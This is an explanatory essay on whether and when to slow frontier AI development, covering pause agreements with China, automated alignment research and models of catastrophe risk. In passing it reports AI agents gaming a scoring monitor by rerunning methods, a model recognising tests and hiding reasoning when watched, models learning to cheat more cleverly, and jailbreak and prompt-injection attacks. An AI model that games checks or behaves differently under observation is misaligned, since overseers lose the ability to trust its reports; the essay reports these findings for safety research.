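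*Agreements Have a Clock* is a working paper that relies on judgments throughout, including scores that Gan chose himself, and he warns that its dates aren't estimates of how long a real treaty would last. When he replaces the mild risks in his scores with the AI Futures Project's much higher ones, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race looks so dangerous that an honest country would rather let a cheating country win than restart it, so the threat to restart doesn't deter cheating.

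The scores also count being overtaken during the pause as a serious defeat, which it may not be. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first. If all that matters is who reaches top-expert AI first, the follower has much less reason to cheat, and a pause could last longer than 18.9 months.

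The shrinking response time is more believable than any particular date, because it depends only on a growing stock of chips that somebody could use in secret. An agreement could keep the response time from shrinking by limiting chips as well as research. Inspectors would have to count chips anyway, so a limit might not add much to the cost of monitoring.

### Export controls or an early deal?

The usual objection to slowing down in the United States is that China would catch up. Amodei takes this seriously and wants to increase the lead before using part of it to slow down. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him saying that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would do this by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking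 equipment to China, protecting models better against theft and acting against unauthorised distillation.

In a policy paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so its safety argument also serves its commercial interests. That is a reason to check its claims carefully, but export controls could still work.

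Amodei's plan includes China. His second step is coordination among companies in democracies, and his third is coordination with authoritarian governments, though he says the steps needn't happen strictly in order. He thinks a worldwide agreement to pause is unlikely.

The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, centres on a deal with China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Lawfare describes the plan's main idea as great transparency about AI research in both the United States and China, so that neither feels it has to race. In the scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and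 audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited clusters.

A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Plan A predicts that verification will improve a great deal during the pause. By 2040 in its scenario, better lie detectors and ways of checking AI work without exposing trade secrets make it possible to be very confident that nobody is running a secret project. Cheaper monitoring makes an agreement last longer in Gan's model, but Plan A depends on technology that nobody has yet shown to be reliable.

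Export controls could make such a deal easier or harder. They should slow a secret Chinese project, which would give the United States more time to respond. But a country that expects to do badly in a race may also expect little from an agreement that preserves its weak position. If Gan assumes the leader gets 55% of the control that the two countries are competing for, instead of half, the agreement ends after 10.8 months instead of 18.9. The controls are more likely to help if American negotiators also offer China something worth keeping, such as a guaranteed share of AI's benefits.

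The model gives more support to the AI Futures Project on timing. An agreement between countries with similar compute needs more monitoring and may never start. If China's compute is catching up, a deal may no longer be possible by the time the danger is obvious. The shorter lag that AISI measured in 2026 adds a little evidence for this.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted the case for slowing down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed it in September because he did not want to lose the American lead, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This hostile reading has some basis, because Amodei does want to restrict China's chips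 while American companies slow down.

The two governments did agree in September to hold talks about advanced AI. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace AI development internationally. Preparing verification would be useful under either Amodei's plan or Plan A, and it doesn't commit anyone to a pause. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring makes an agreement last almost 13 months longer.

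## What can safety researchers do with extra time, and when is it worth most?

Amodei now wants to slow AI down, but he thinks the idea made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not work coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception. He compares studying them for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

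### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter of March 2023. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted developers and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, while researchers worked on making existing models more reliable and easier to understand. The signatories also wanted new laws and regulators.

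Nobody paused, but safety researchers got a fair amount done in the next six months. In May OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations of what each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 responds to, and about 1,000 of the explanations scored well. The same month, another team showed that a chatbot's step-by-step reasoning can leave out the real reason for its answer. If the correct option in every example question was (A), the models became more likely to answer (A), but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In July researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere found strings of gibberish that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. They developed the strings on small open models, but the strings often worked on ChatGPT too. In August the group that later became METR gave agents built on GPT-4 and Claude twelve tasks related to surviving on the internet without human help, and the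 agents completed only the easiest.

The August result supports Amodei, since researchers could learn little about dangerous agents when no agent could do anything dangerous. The other results count against his comparison with bacteria. Researchers still use gibberish strings as one of the standard attacks when testing models, and whether a model's written reasoning is honest matters much more in 2026 than it did then.

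All of this happened without a pause, and a pause might not have added much to it, because researchers would have had the same models to study either way. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, and no company released a clearly stronger model than GPT-4 until early 2024. A pause would have most affected companies trying to catch up, such as Google, which was training Gemini.

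Setting up the protocols and audits, however, doesn't require a strong model. Amodei's first step in 2026 is for outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company, which is close to what the signatories wanted in 2023. Companies that had agreed to it then would have had three years of practice by now. His objection to the letter is a good one for experiments on models, but he overlooks work that takes time to organise however capable the models are.

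### Why a later month may be worth more

A month of safety research may be worth more the closer it comes to the arrival of dangerous AI. Paul Christiano argued this in a forum comment in early 2023. He thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, although the average difference was smaller. Companies and governments also spend more on a risk that looks immediate.

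It follows that faster progress today can be worth having if it makes progress slower later. This could happen if early progress uses up the easy improvements and the spare chips, which is the reverse of an overhang. In Christiano's example, the world loses one year now and gets back half a year later. It breaks even if later years are twice as good for safety. In general, the break-even point is where

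*time regained later × value of later time compared with earlier time = time lost now*

If later time is ten times as valuable as time now, regaining a little over five weeks later makes up for losing a year now. By the same arithmetic, if later time is twice as valuable, a pause that gains a year now but loses half a year later to an overhang only breaks even.

Christiano guessed that AI progress had switched from helping to hurting around the time of GPT-3, so he wasn't recommending that anyone speed it up. He thought the world would probably have been better off if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010. AI might then have reached its 2023 abilities by 2018, and progress after that would have been slower because developers would already have made the easy improvements and started doing large training runs.

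The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that time lost early will be regained later. The early loss is certain, but a speed-up may attract money and competitors, as ChatGPT did, as well as using up easy ideas, in which case the lost time isn't regained.

The argument is more persuasive as advice to a careful company about when to use its lead. A company that is four months ahead can stop for four months only once. If it stops while models are fairly harmless, it will have no lead left when they become dangerous. Preparing standards and ways to verify an agreement doesn't use up any lead, and it may make a longer slowdown possible later.

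In three lectures in November 2026, Christiano, who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking only for himself, said the time to slow down had probably come (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He wants developers to go slowly until they and governments have the security, risk management and rules that would let them slow down sharply when it matters most. On this view, extra time now is useful partly because it makes more time easier to get later.

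### People, concepts and a late period that may not come

Even the most valuable months are of little use without researchers ready to work in them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research nonprofit, emphasises that safety resources compound, because researchers train other researchers and build on past findings. The effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. Hiring quickly in the last few months could not replace those years of growth, because new people have to learn the subject from someone.

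Some safety problems may need years of thought more than better models. One is how to get an AI to report what it knows when no human can check the answer. A stronger model gives researchers more examples to study, but they still have to work out what would count as a solution.

The late period could also be very short. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm in November 2026 was METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to tell by how much. If the pace doubles again, a stage that would have lasted a year lasts six months. Each month would then have to be twice as useful to researchers for the stage to give them the same benefit.

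In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback should 2027 pass without such a system. That seems right. A field that prepares only for next year will stop training people, but it also can't count on having until 2035 to use the people it trains.

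### Automated alignment researchers

Extra time late in AI development would be much more valuable if AI could do a good part of the safety research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether models could help alignment research as much as they were already helping to build their successors. Anthropic gave AI agents one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and found that the agents outperformed human researchers on it.

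Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of problems as part of an Anthropic fellowship programme. They picked ten failures that public tests can already measure: deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests that a model complies with), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) and concealing uncertainty. For each one, the work went as follows:

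1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared guide to known methods.
2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about half an hour on one chip.
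5. A separate program scored the result. The agents read one another's scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes. The agents had three to five tests per failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third would score 40% overall, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that made no improvement on even one test would score zero overall.

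The agents made progress on all ten failures. The top-scoring methods also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans never saw a score and couldn't try again, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers closed an average of 20%. The agents' best method did only 20% better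 than the best human proposal.

The difference in cost is more impressive than the difference in quality. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, while each human cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, less than one hour of a researcher's time. The agents did no better when a human gave them an idea to start from.

The methods may have made the models worse in other ways. Anthropic says they didn't degrade capabilities, but scores on following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error and so passed the study's check, but a drop in all ten cases is hard to explain by chance.

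In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. Using a weaker model to align a stronger one is closer to what companies hope to do. But the two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's index, about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate, so the trial is weak evidence that a model could align a much stronger one.

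The monitor caught 39 attempts to cheat among 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. An agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have got away with more, because the monitor, Opus 4.8, was checking the same kind of model.

If these results hold up, researchers need only days to reduce a failure that can already be measured. They need extra time mostly for failures that nobody has noticed yet, or that no test captures. Chen and colleagues also expect the method to be slower on harder failures, some of which may appear only after an agent has worked for days, whereas capabilities researchers usually get feedback sooner.

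*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to forecast which kind of research AI will speed up first. It rates five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. The weighted average is 5.2 for safety and 6.4 for capabilities. The largest difference comes from how easily researchers can tell whether something worked, where capabilities areas average 7.5 and safety areas 3.4. Safety research scores better on compute, because less of it has to wait for chips. The weights are one person's judgment after about a week's thought, and doubling the weight on compute would almost close the gap, with safety at 5.9 and capabilities at 6.0.

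One commenter expected the order to change as models improve. Once a model can do most week-long tasks, capabilities researchers may have to wait a long time to learn whether its successor is better, while much alignment research could continue with tasks that take minutes or hours. Such short tasks could plausibly be enough to study the failures in the study by Chen and colleagues, but not failures that only show up over days.

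A developer can also influence the order directly. The forecast suggests letting safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period does this on a smaller scale, because it exempts safety work. The forecast also recommends turning more safety problems into tasks with a measurable score, so that agents can work on them once the agents are good enough.

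### Stronger models are harder to test

A model that is good enough to help with safety research may also be harder to study. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised many of its tests and, according to Rodriguez, wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. A model that behaves well in a test it recognises may behave differently elsewhere, and researchers can learn less from its reasoning if it writes less of it down.

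Anthropic also found, when it reviewed security incidents involving its own models, that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. But it says that a model's most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

Some safety testing takes calendar time. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points out that problems with memory, long tasks or large groups of agents take longer to surface than a wrong answer does. The proposed waiting period would begin when a developer filed a short fingerprint of a new model's weights with an auditor, and might last 10 days at first and 90 later. Developers could continue training during that period, because otherwise they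 might submit fewer versions for testing.

If models keep getting harder to understand, the value of an extra month of research will stop rising before the end. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's prediction that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow. People would then have to rely on AI to check AI. The best time for a slowdown may therefore be when models are strong enough to have the problems that matter but researchers can still learn a good deal about them. The evidence from 2026 suggests that this time has begun, but it may not last.

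### The safety tax

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt has a useful way to think about when to delay. He treats the "safety tax", the extra effort needed to make an AI system safe beyond the effort of making it work, as depending on how capable the system is. The tax may be small for a weak chatbot and much larger for a system that could deceive its testers.

The table gives an invented example. One unit of safety work is the amount the field now does in a month, and the work carries over from each level to the next.

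| Capability level | Arrives after | Total safety work needed | Work finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 3 units | 6 units |
| 2 | 12 months | 9 units | 12 units |
| 3 | 18 months | 30 units | 18 units |
| 4 | 24 months | 36 units | 24 units |

Safety work is ahead until level 3, where it falls 12 units short. A 12-month delay at any time before level 3 would close this gap, but a delay after level 3 would come too late. If safety research goes twice as fast once researchers have a level 2 model, the gap is only 6 units, and either a three-month delay after level 2 arrives or a six-month delay before it would be enough.

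Nobody knows where the steep part of the curve is. If it comes when models first become good researchers, developers will need to have done the safety work before they can safely rely on those models for help. If it comes later, AI that developers still trust can do much of the work. Amodei's hopes for a year or two fit the second case better.

Cotton-Barratt also gives reasons to prefer work on scenarios where AI arrives soon. People can see more clearly what would help in those scenarios, and a year's work adds more when the field has done little so far.

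Forethought weighs such reasons against the advantages of longer preparation. It considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, it assesses leverage, or how much good a given effort would do if that date were correct. It finds that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most leverage if the date is two to ten years away. It thinks experienced researchers should concentrate on the earlier part of that range and funders on the later part, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully at short notice.

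Forethought also estimates that, if people avoided a takeover, the future would be 30% to 50% better with the 2035 date than with 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. It estimates that the future would be 55% to 90% better with 2035 than with 2045, because China and other authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then.

Leverage measures where one person's effort counts most, not how safe the world is, so the leverage estimates don't by themselves justify delaying AI by about eight years and then ending the delay. A researcher may have less to contribute in 2035 precisely because governments have taken up the problem. Also, in Forethought's later scenarios, AI usually arrives late because it was hard to build, so progress at the end is probably slow too. A deliberate pause in a world where AI is easy to build would provide the extra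 years without slowing progress at the end.

### One or two years against many

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time is enough. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. It doesn't believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the research. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown needed, so the project concludes that a slowdown this long probably requires an international agreement.

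Part of the disagreement is about how far the risk should fall. Amodei says a year or two could greatly reduce it, while Lifland asks what would make it very small. If each year of work halved a 40% risk, two years would reduce it to 10%, which is a great reduction but still far from safe.

The rest is about how hard the unsolved problems are. The study of automated researchers supports Amodei's view where the failures are known and measurable, but it has little bearing on the systems Lifland worries about, which are better than their overseers at everything. Christiano warned in his lectures that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise them for cheating, and that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. Neither Amodei nor Lifland derives his number of years from a list of the work to be done, so both numbers are best read as showing how hard they think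 alignment is. Lifland's caution seems better supported for superintelligence, because a test that today's models can recognise is a poor basis for high confidence about much stronger ones.

Amodei's proposals would not provide the time he asks for. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran his proposed waiting period through the AI Futures Project's latest model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, which is in line with Lifland's estimates.

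The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a longer slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. A government that plans for a long slowdown can end it early if researchers solve alignment in two years. But if it plans for two years and needs ten, it may have to open negotiations with China after its companies have already used up their lead.

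## When does waiting lower the total risk, and what does it cost?

A long slowdown gives researchers more time, but people keep using the models that exist when it begins. If those models are already dangerous, every extra month of use is another chance for something to go badly wrong. Waiting lowers the total risk only if what researchers learn reduces the danger by more than the wait adds. Even then, people may be unwilling to accept the harm from waiting, including deaths from diseases that a more capable AI might have cured.

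### Danger by the month and danger by the step

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in some condition, like the risk of an asteroid strike on a planet that can't deflect one. A step risk comes all at once with an event, such as switching on a new kind of machine. For AI, each month spent with a model of a given strength carries a state risk, and each advance to a stronger model carries a step risk.

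Waiting adds to the risk from the current model and does not by itself change the risk of moving to the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's model has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and that moving to the next model carries a 5% chance. A company that moves on after two months runs a total risk of about 6%. If it waits twelve months and nobody learns anything, the total is 10.5%. Even if research during the wait made the move perfectly safe, the total would still be 5.8%, almost the same as moving after two months. For the wait to be clearly worthwhile, the research would also have to make the current model safer or reduce the risk from several later models.

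Longer calculations use hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazard rates add up over time, which probabilities don't, and the total *H* converts back into a probability:

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*)

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which is an 11% chance of catastrophe. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39.

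### A year's pause, worked through

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a working paper, applies this to a single AI company. It includes rivals only as a limit on how late the company may be. Gan, the economist who also modelled agreements between countries, says he had Claude derive and check the algebra and write the code, then checked all of it himself.

The model covers the period from an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's programmers, to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this would take 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would be about 40%. All three numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Other people's estimates are much lower, though they don't cover exactly the same event.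 Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

He represents the assessors and the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, during which the company does its usual amount of safety research and its stock of chips stands still. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. At full speed the total hazard is 1.386.
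2. Each month of safety research adds 0.086 units of protection, which removes 8.3% of all later hazard.
3. After 12 months the company has 1.03 units. That multiplies later hazard by *e*^(−1.03), or 0.356, and reduces it from 1.386 to 0.493.
4. The existing model is a danger during the pause. Its hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as researchers learn, so the year adds 0.018.
5. The new total is 0.511, which is a 40% chance of catastrophe.

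Gan chose 0.086 to produce the 40%, so the 40% is not a finding. The calculation does show what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply. Anyone who accepts both percentages, and who thinks a year's pause fairly represents the stricter regime, has to believe that a month of ordinary safety research removes about a twelfth of the remaining danger. Nobody has measured what fraction it removes.

If research achieves nothing, the third step disappears and the pause only adds risk. Twelve months at a hazard of 0.00235 a month add 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 75.7%. The increase is small because the first model is fairly safe. By the end of the 18 months, the state hazard in Gan's scenario is about 0.6 a month, so a one-month pause then would raise the chance from 75% to 86% if researchers learned nothing from it.

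### When in the climb to pause

How much a month of pausing is worth, measured in total hazard removed, is roughly

*knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead − hazard of the model in use*

At the start of Gan's scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It falls as the models get stronger and turns negative after 15.9 of the 18 months. By then the model in use is very dangerous, and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

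This need not contradict the argument that a later month of safety research is worth more, because Gan starts counting only when AI can do all of a company's programming. Even his first month is late by the standards of the 2023 pause letter. He also tests the assumptions that stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end, and that half of what researchers learn from the first model no longer applies to the last. Either assumption alone hardly moves the best starting date. Together they move it to month 9.2, where a year-long pause that shifts research compute to safety leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe. The same pause at month 0 leaves a 30% chance, and no pause leaves 75%. By these estimates, waiting until month 9.2 would lower the risk by three percentage points more than pausing at month 0, but a government that waited might miss its chance to pause and lose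 the 45-point reduction available at month 0.

If chips keep piling up during a pause, the pause may lower the risk even when research achieves nothing, because the company moves faster afterwards and spends less time with its most dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start with no research progress adds 0.028 of hazard while it lasts and removes 0.201 later, so the chance of catastrophe falls by almost five percentage points. This overhang of unused chips would then be an argument for pausing. The result assumes that the danger of a step depends only on how far the company advances, not how fast, which is doubtful because people who advance quickly have less time to notice that something is wrong.

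A steady slowdown doesn't have this advantage, because the company spends longer at every level, including the dangerous ones. If safety research is useless, compute floors that use up a year of delay raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A lag on the models used for research, which adds most of its delay near the end, raises it by 16.8 points.

### Promising safety and speed together

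A regulator may want to promise two things: that the danger in any month will stay below a ceiling, and that no advance will come more than a certain number of months late. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6% for each, and the deadline at 12 months, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up. He then works out how productive safety research has to be for both promises to hold:

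1. With no safety research at all, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Cutting it 57-fold takes 5.84 halvings.
3. If the company moves all its compute into safety, it has 20 times as much for that purpose but learns only 2.74 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. Each halving then takes 2.94 months, so all of them take at least 17.2 months.
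4. The company has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows.
5. Safety research therefore has to be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan's fitted value.

Below 0.57, no policy can fulfill both promises. Such a policy might not exist even at 0.57, because the calculation assumes that safety research uses all the compute for the whole period, which leaves none for building the final model.

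Under Gan's main policy, the company puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months before it starts development. Its compute quadruples in that time, so an eighth of it is then enough to do the same development it would have done at full speed, and the rest stays on safety research. This works if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times, he doesn't know whether any policy would work.

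| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling at the fitted value | 75% at the fitted value | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 8% at 0.69, 2% at the fitted value | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare compute with customers | 1 (the fitted value) | 8% at the fitted value | 4.1% |

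The 13% figure understates the loss under the main policy, which would give customers nothing for 30 months. The percentage is low because compute and models improve so quickly in the scenario that the first two years account for only about 7% of the five-year value. A company with no customers would have no revenue, yet its compute is still assumed to double every six months. Without that growth, the company couldn't repeat its development with an eighth of its chips. A government would probably have to pay for the chips, so the policy in the third row is more realistic for a private company, though it still gives up about half the value of the first two years.

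Some of the results change little under different assumptions. If the full-speed risk is lower than 75%, Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion and the productivity needed stays the same. If the 18 months become 36, the two limits fall slightly, to 0.50 and 0.59, but the main policy reduces five-year services by 43%.

A monthly ceiling also protects people less than it appears to. A company that ran at the ceiling, a hazard of 0.0492 a month, for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk under Gan's policies is far lower only because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on the total hazard over the whole period would be a better commitment.

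### The patient who can wait for a better surgeon

Gan measures the harm of delay in lost services, while Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures it in lost lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks a superintelligence that works as intended could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, who may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

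His simplest model makes these assumptions:

- Only people alive today count. Future generations don't.
- Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left.
- If it goes well, everybody keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.
- If it goes badly, everybody dies.

If people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well, then building it now gives them a longer average life than never building it, as long as the risk that it kills them is below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33%.

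The choice is more interesting when people can wait. Safety work then reduces the risk by some fraction each year, and Bostrom calculates how long a person who wants the longest expected life should want to wait:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
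| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the first column are relative, so a 10% fall takes a 50% risk to 45%. Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, while very slow progress means that people die during a wait that barely lowers the risk.

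All these waits follow from one rule. If the death rate after success is close to zero, people should stop waiting when the remaining risk falls to about

*yearly death rate while waiting / (yearly death rate while waiting + yearly rate at which the risk falls)*

In the model, people have 40 years of life left on average, so the death rate is 2.5% a year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the rule is to stop waiting once it is a little under 20%, so someone facing a 20% risk should wait only a few months.

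Bostrom's 9.4-year wait lengthens to 11.3 years if later years are valued less (by 3% a year), and shortens to 6.7 if life after superintelligence is also assumed to be twice as good. In a more elaborate version of his model, researchers learn fastest just after they have a system that is ready to use. He supposes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that. For starting risks between 5% and 50%, the best pause once the system is ready lasts about 4 to 16 months. If five years of slow safety progress would otherwise come first, it is often better to skip them and pause at the end. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach a usable system quickly and then pause before deploying it.

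He doesn't think the models support a particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving AI work into the military or becoming permanent because nobody is willing to end it. He finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its own lead, because this requires no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor catches up.

On the AI Futures Project's numbers, the paper doesn't support hurrying. Gan's fitted productivity corresponds to a 64% fall in risk each year. If the risk starts at 75%, the best wait under Bostrom's rule is a little over three years, more than three times as long as Gan's deadline allows. People who accept both risk figures should want a long delay even if they care only about saving people alive today.

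### Who counts, and who dies while waiting?

Most critical comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are about its first assumption, which ignores future generations. One commenter wrote that this assumption settles the answer before any calculation, and that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have bet everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this view. He considers it one part of a more plausible view and wanted to find out what it implies.

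They also disagreed about whether governments already reason this way. Bostrom thinks voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now, and not much to foreigners alive today. His critic pointed to plans for climate change and nuclear waste that extend far beyond the planners' lifetimes, and expected almost any politician to be horrified if everyone alive became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Another participant cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people didn't consider extinction uniquely bad. Most people probably care somewhat about humanity's future but can't say how much of their own lives they would give up for it. A model that ignores future generations is therefore useful for setting a lower limit on how long to wait, but it is a poor guide to the best length of delay.

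Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, uses nearly the same mathematics as Bostrom but counts only extinction. Waiting exposes people to extinction from other causes, a risk he sets at 0.1% a year for illustration. If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, then under the rule people should wait until it is about 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 39 years, compared with Bostrom's 9.4. The only important difference is the yearly risk of death while waiting, which is 0.1% for Binder and 2.5% for Bostrom.

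Bostrom's 2.5% a year is also too high for short waits. About 0.76% of the world's population, or 62 million people, dies each year. Bostrom gets his figure by spreading deaths evenly over a 40-year life expectancy, although most people alive today will die decades from now. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, using the actual death rate lengthens the best wait from 2.6 years to about four. His average is more reasonable for waits of several decades, because today's population would be much older by then.

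He also assumes that medicine hardly improves without superintelligence, except in some variants. If weaker AI or ordinary biological research slowed ageing first, fewer people would die during a delay. When he assumes that the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old once superintelligence is ready but before it is used, the best waiting times get longer, in some cases by decades.

A 75-year-old with heart disease loses much more from a ten-year wait than a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom argues that this favours building sooner if we give extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of social policy do. But the old and the sick may also want their grandchildren to live, and would presumably accept some risk to themselves for that.

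### Does growth make the world safer?

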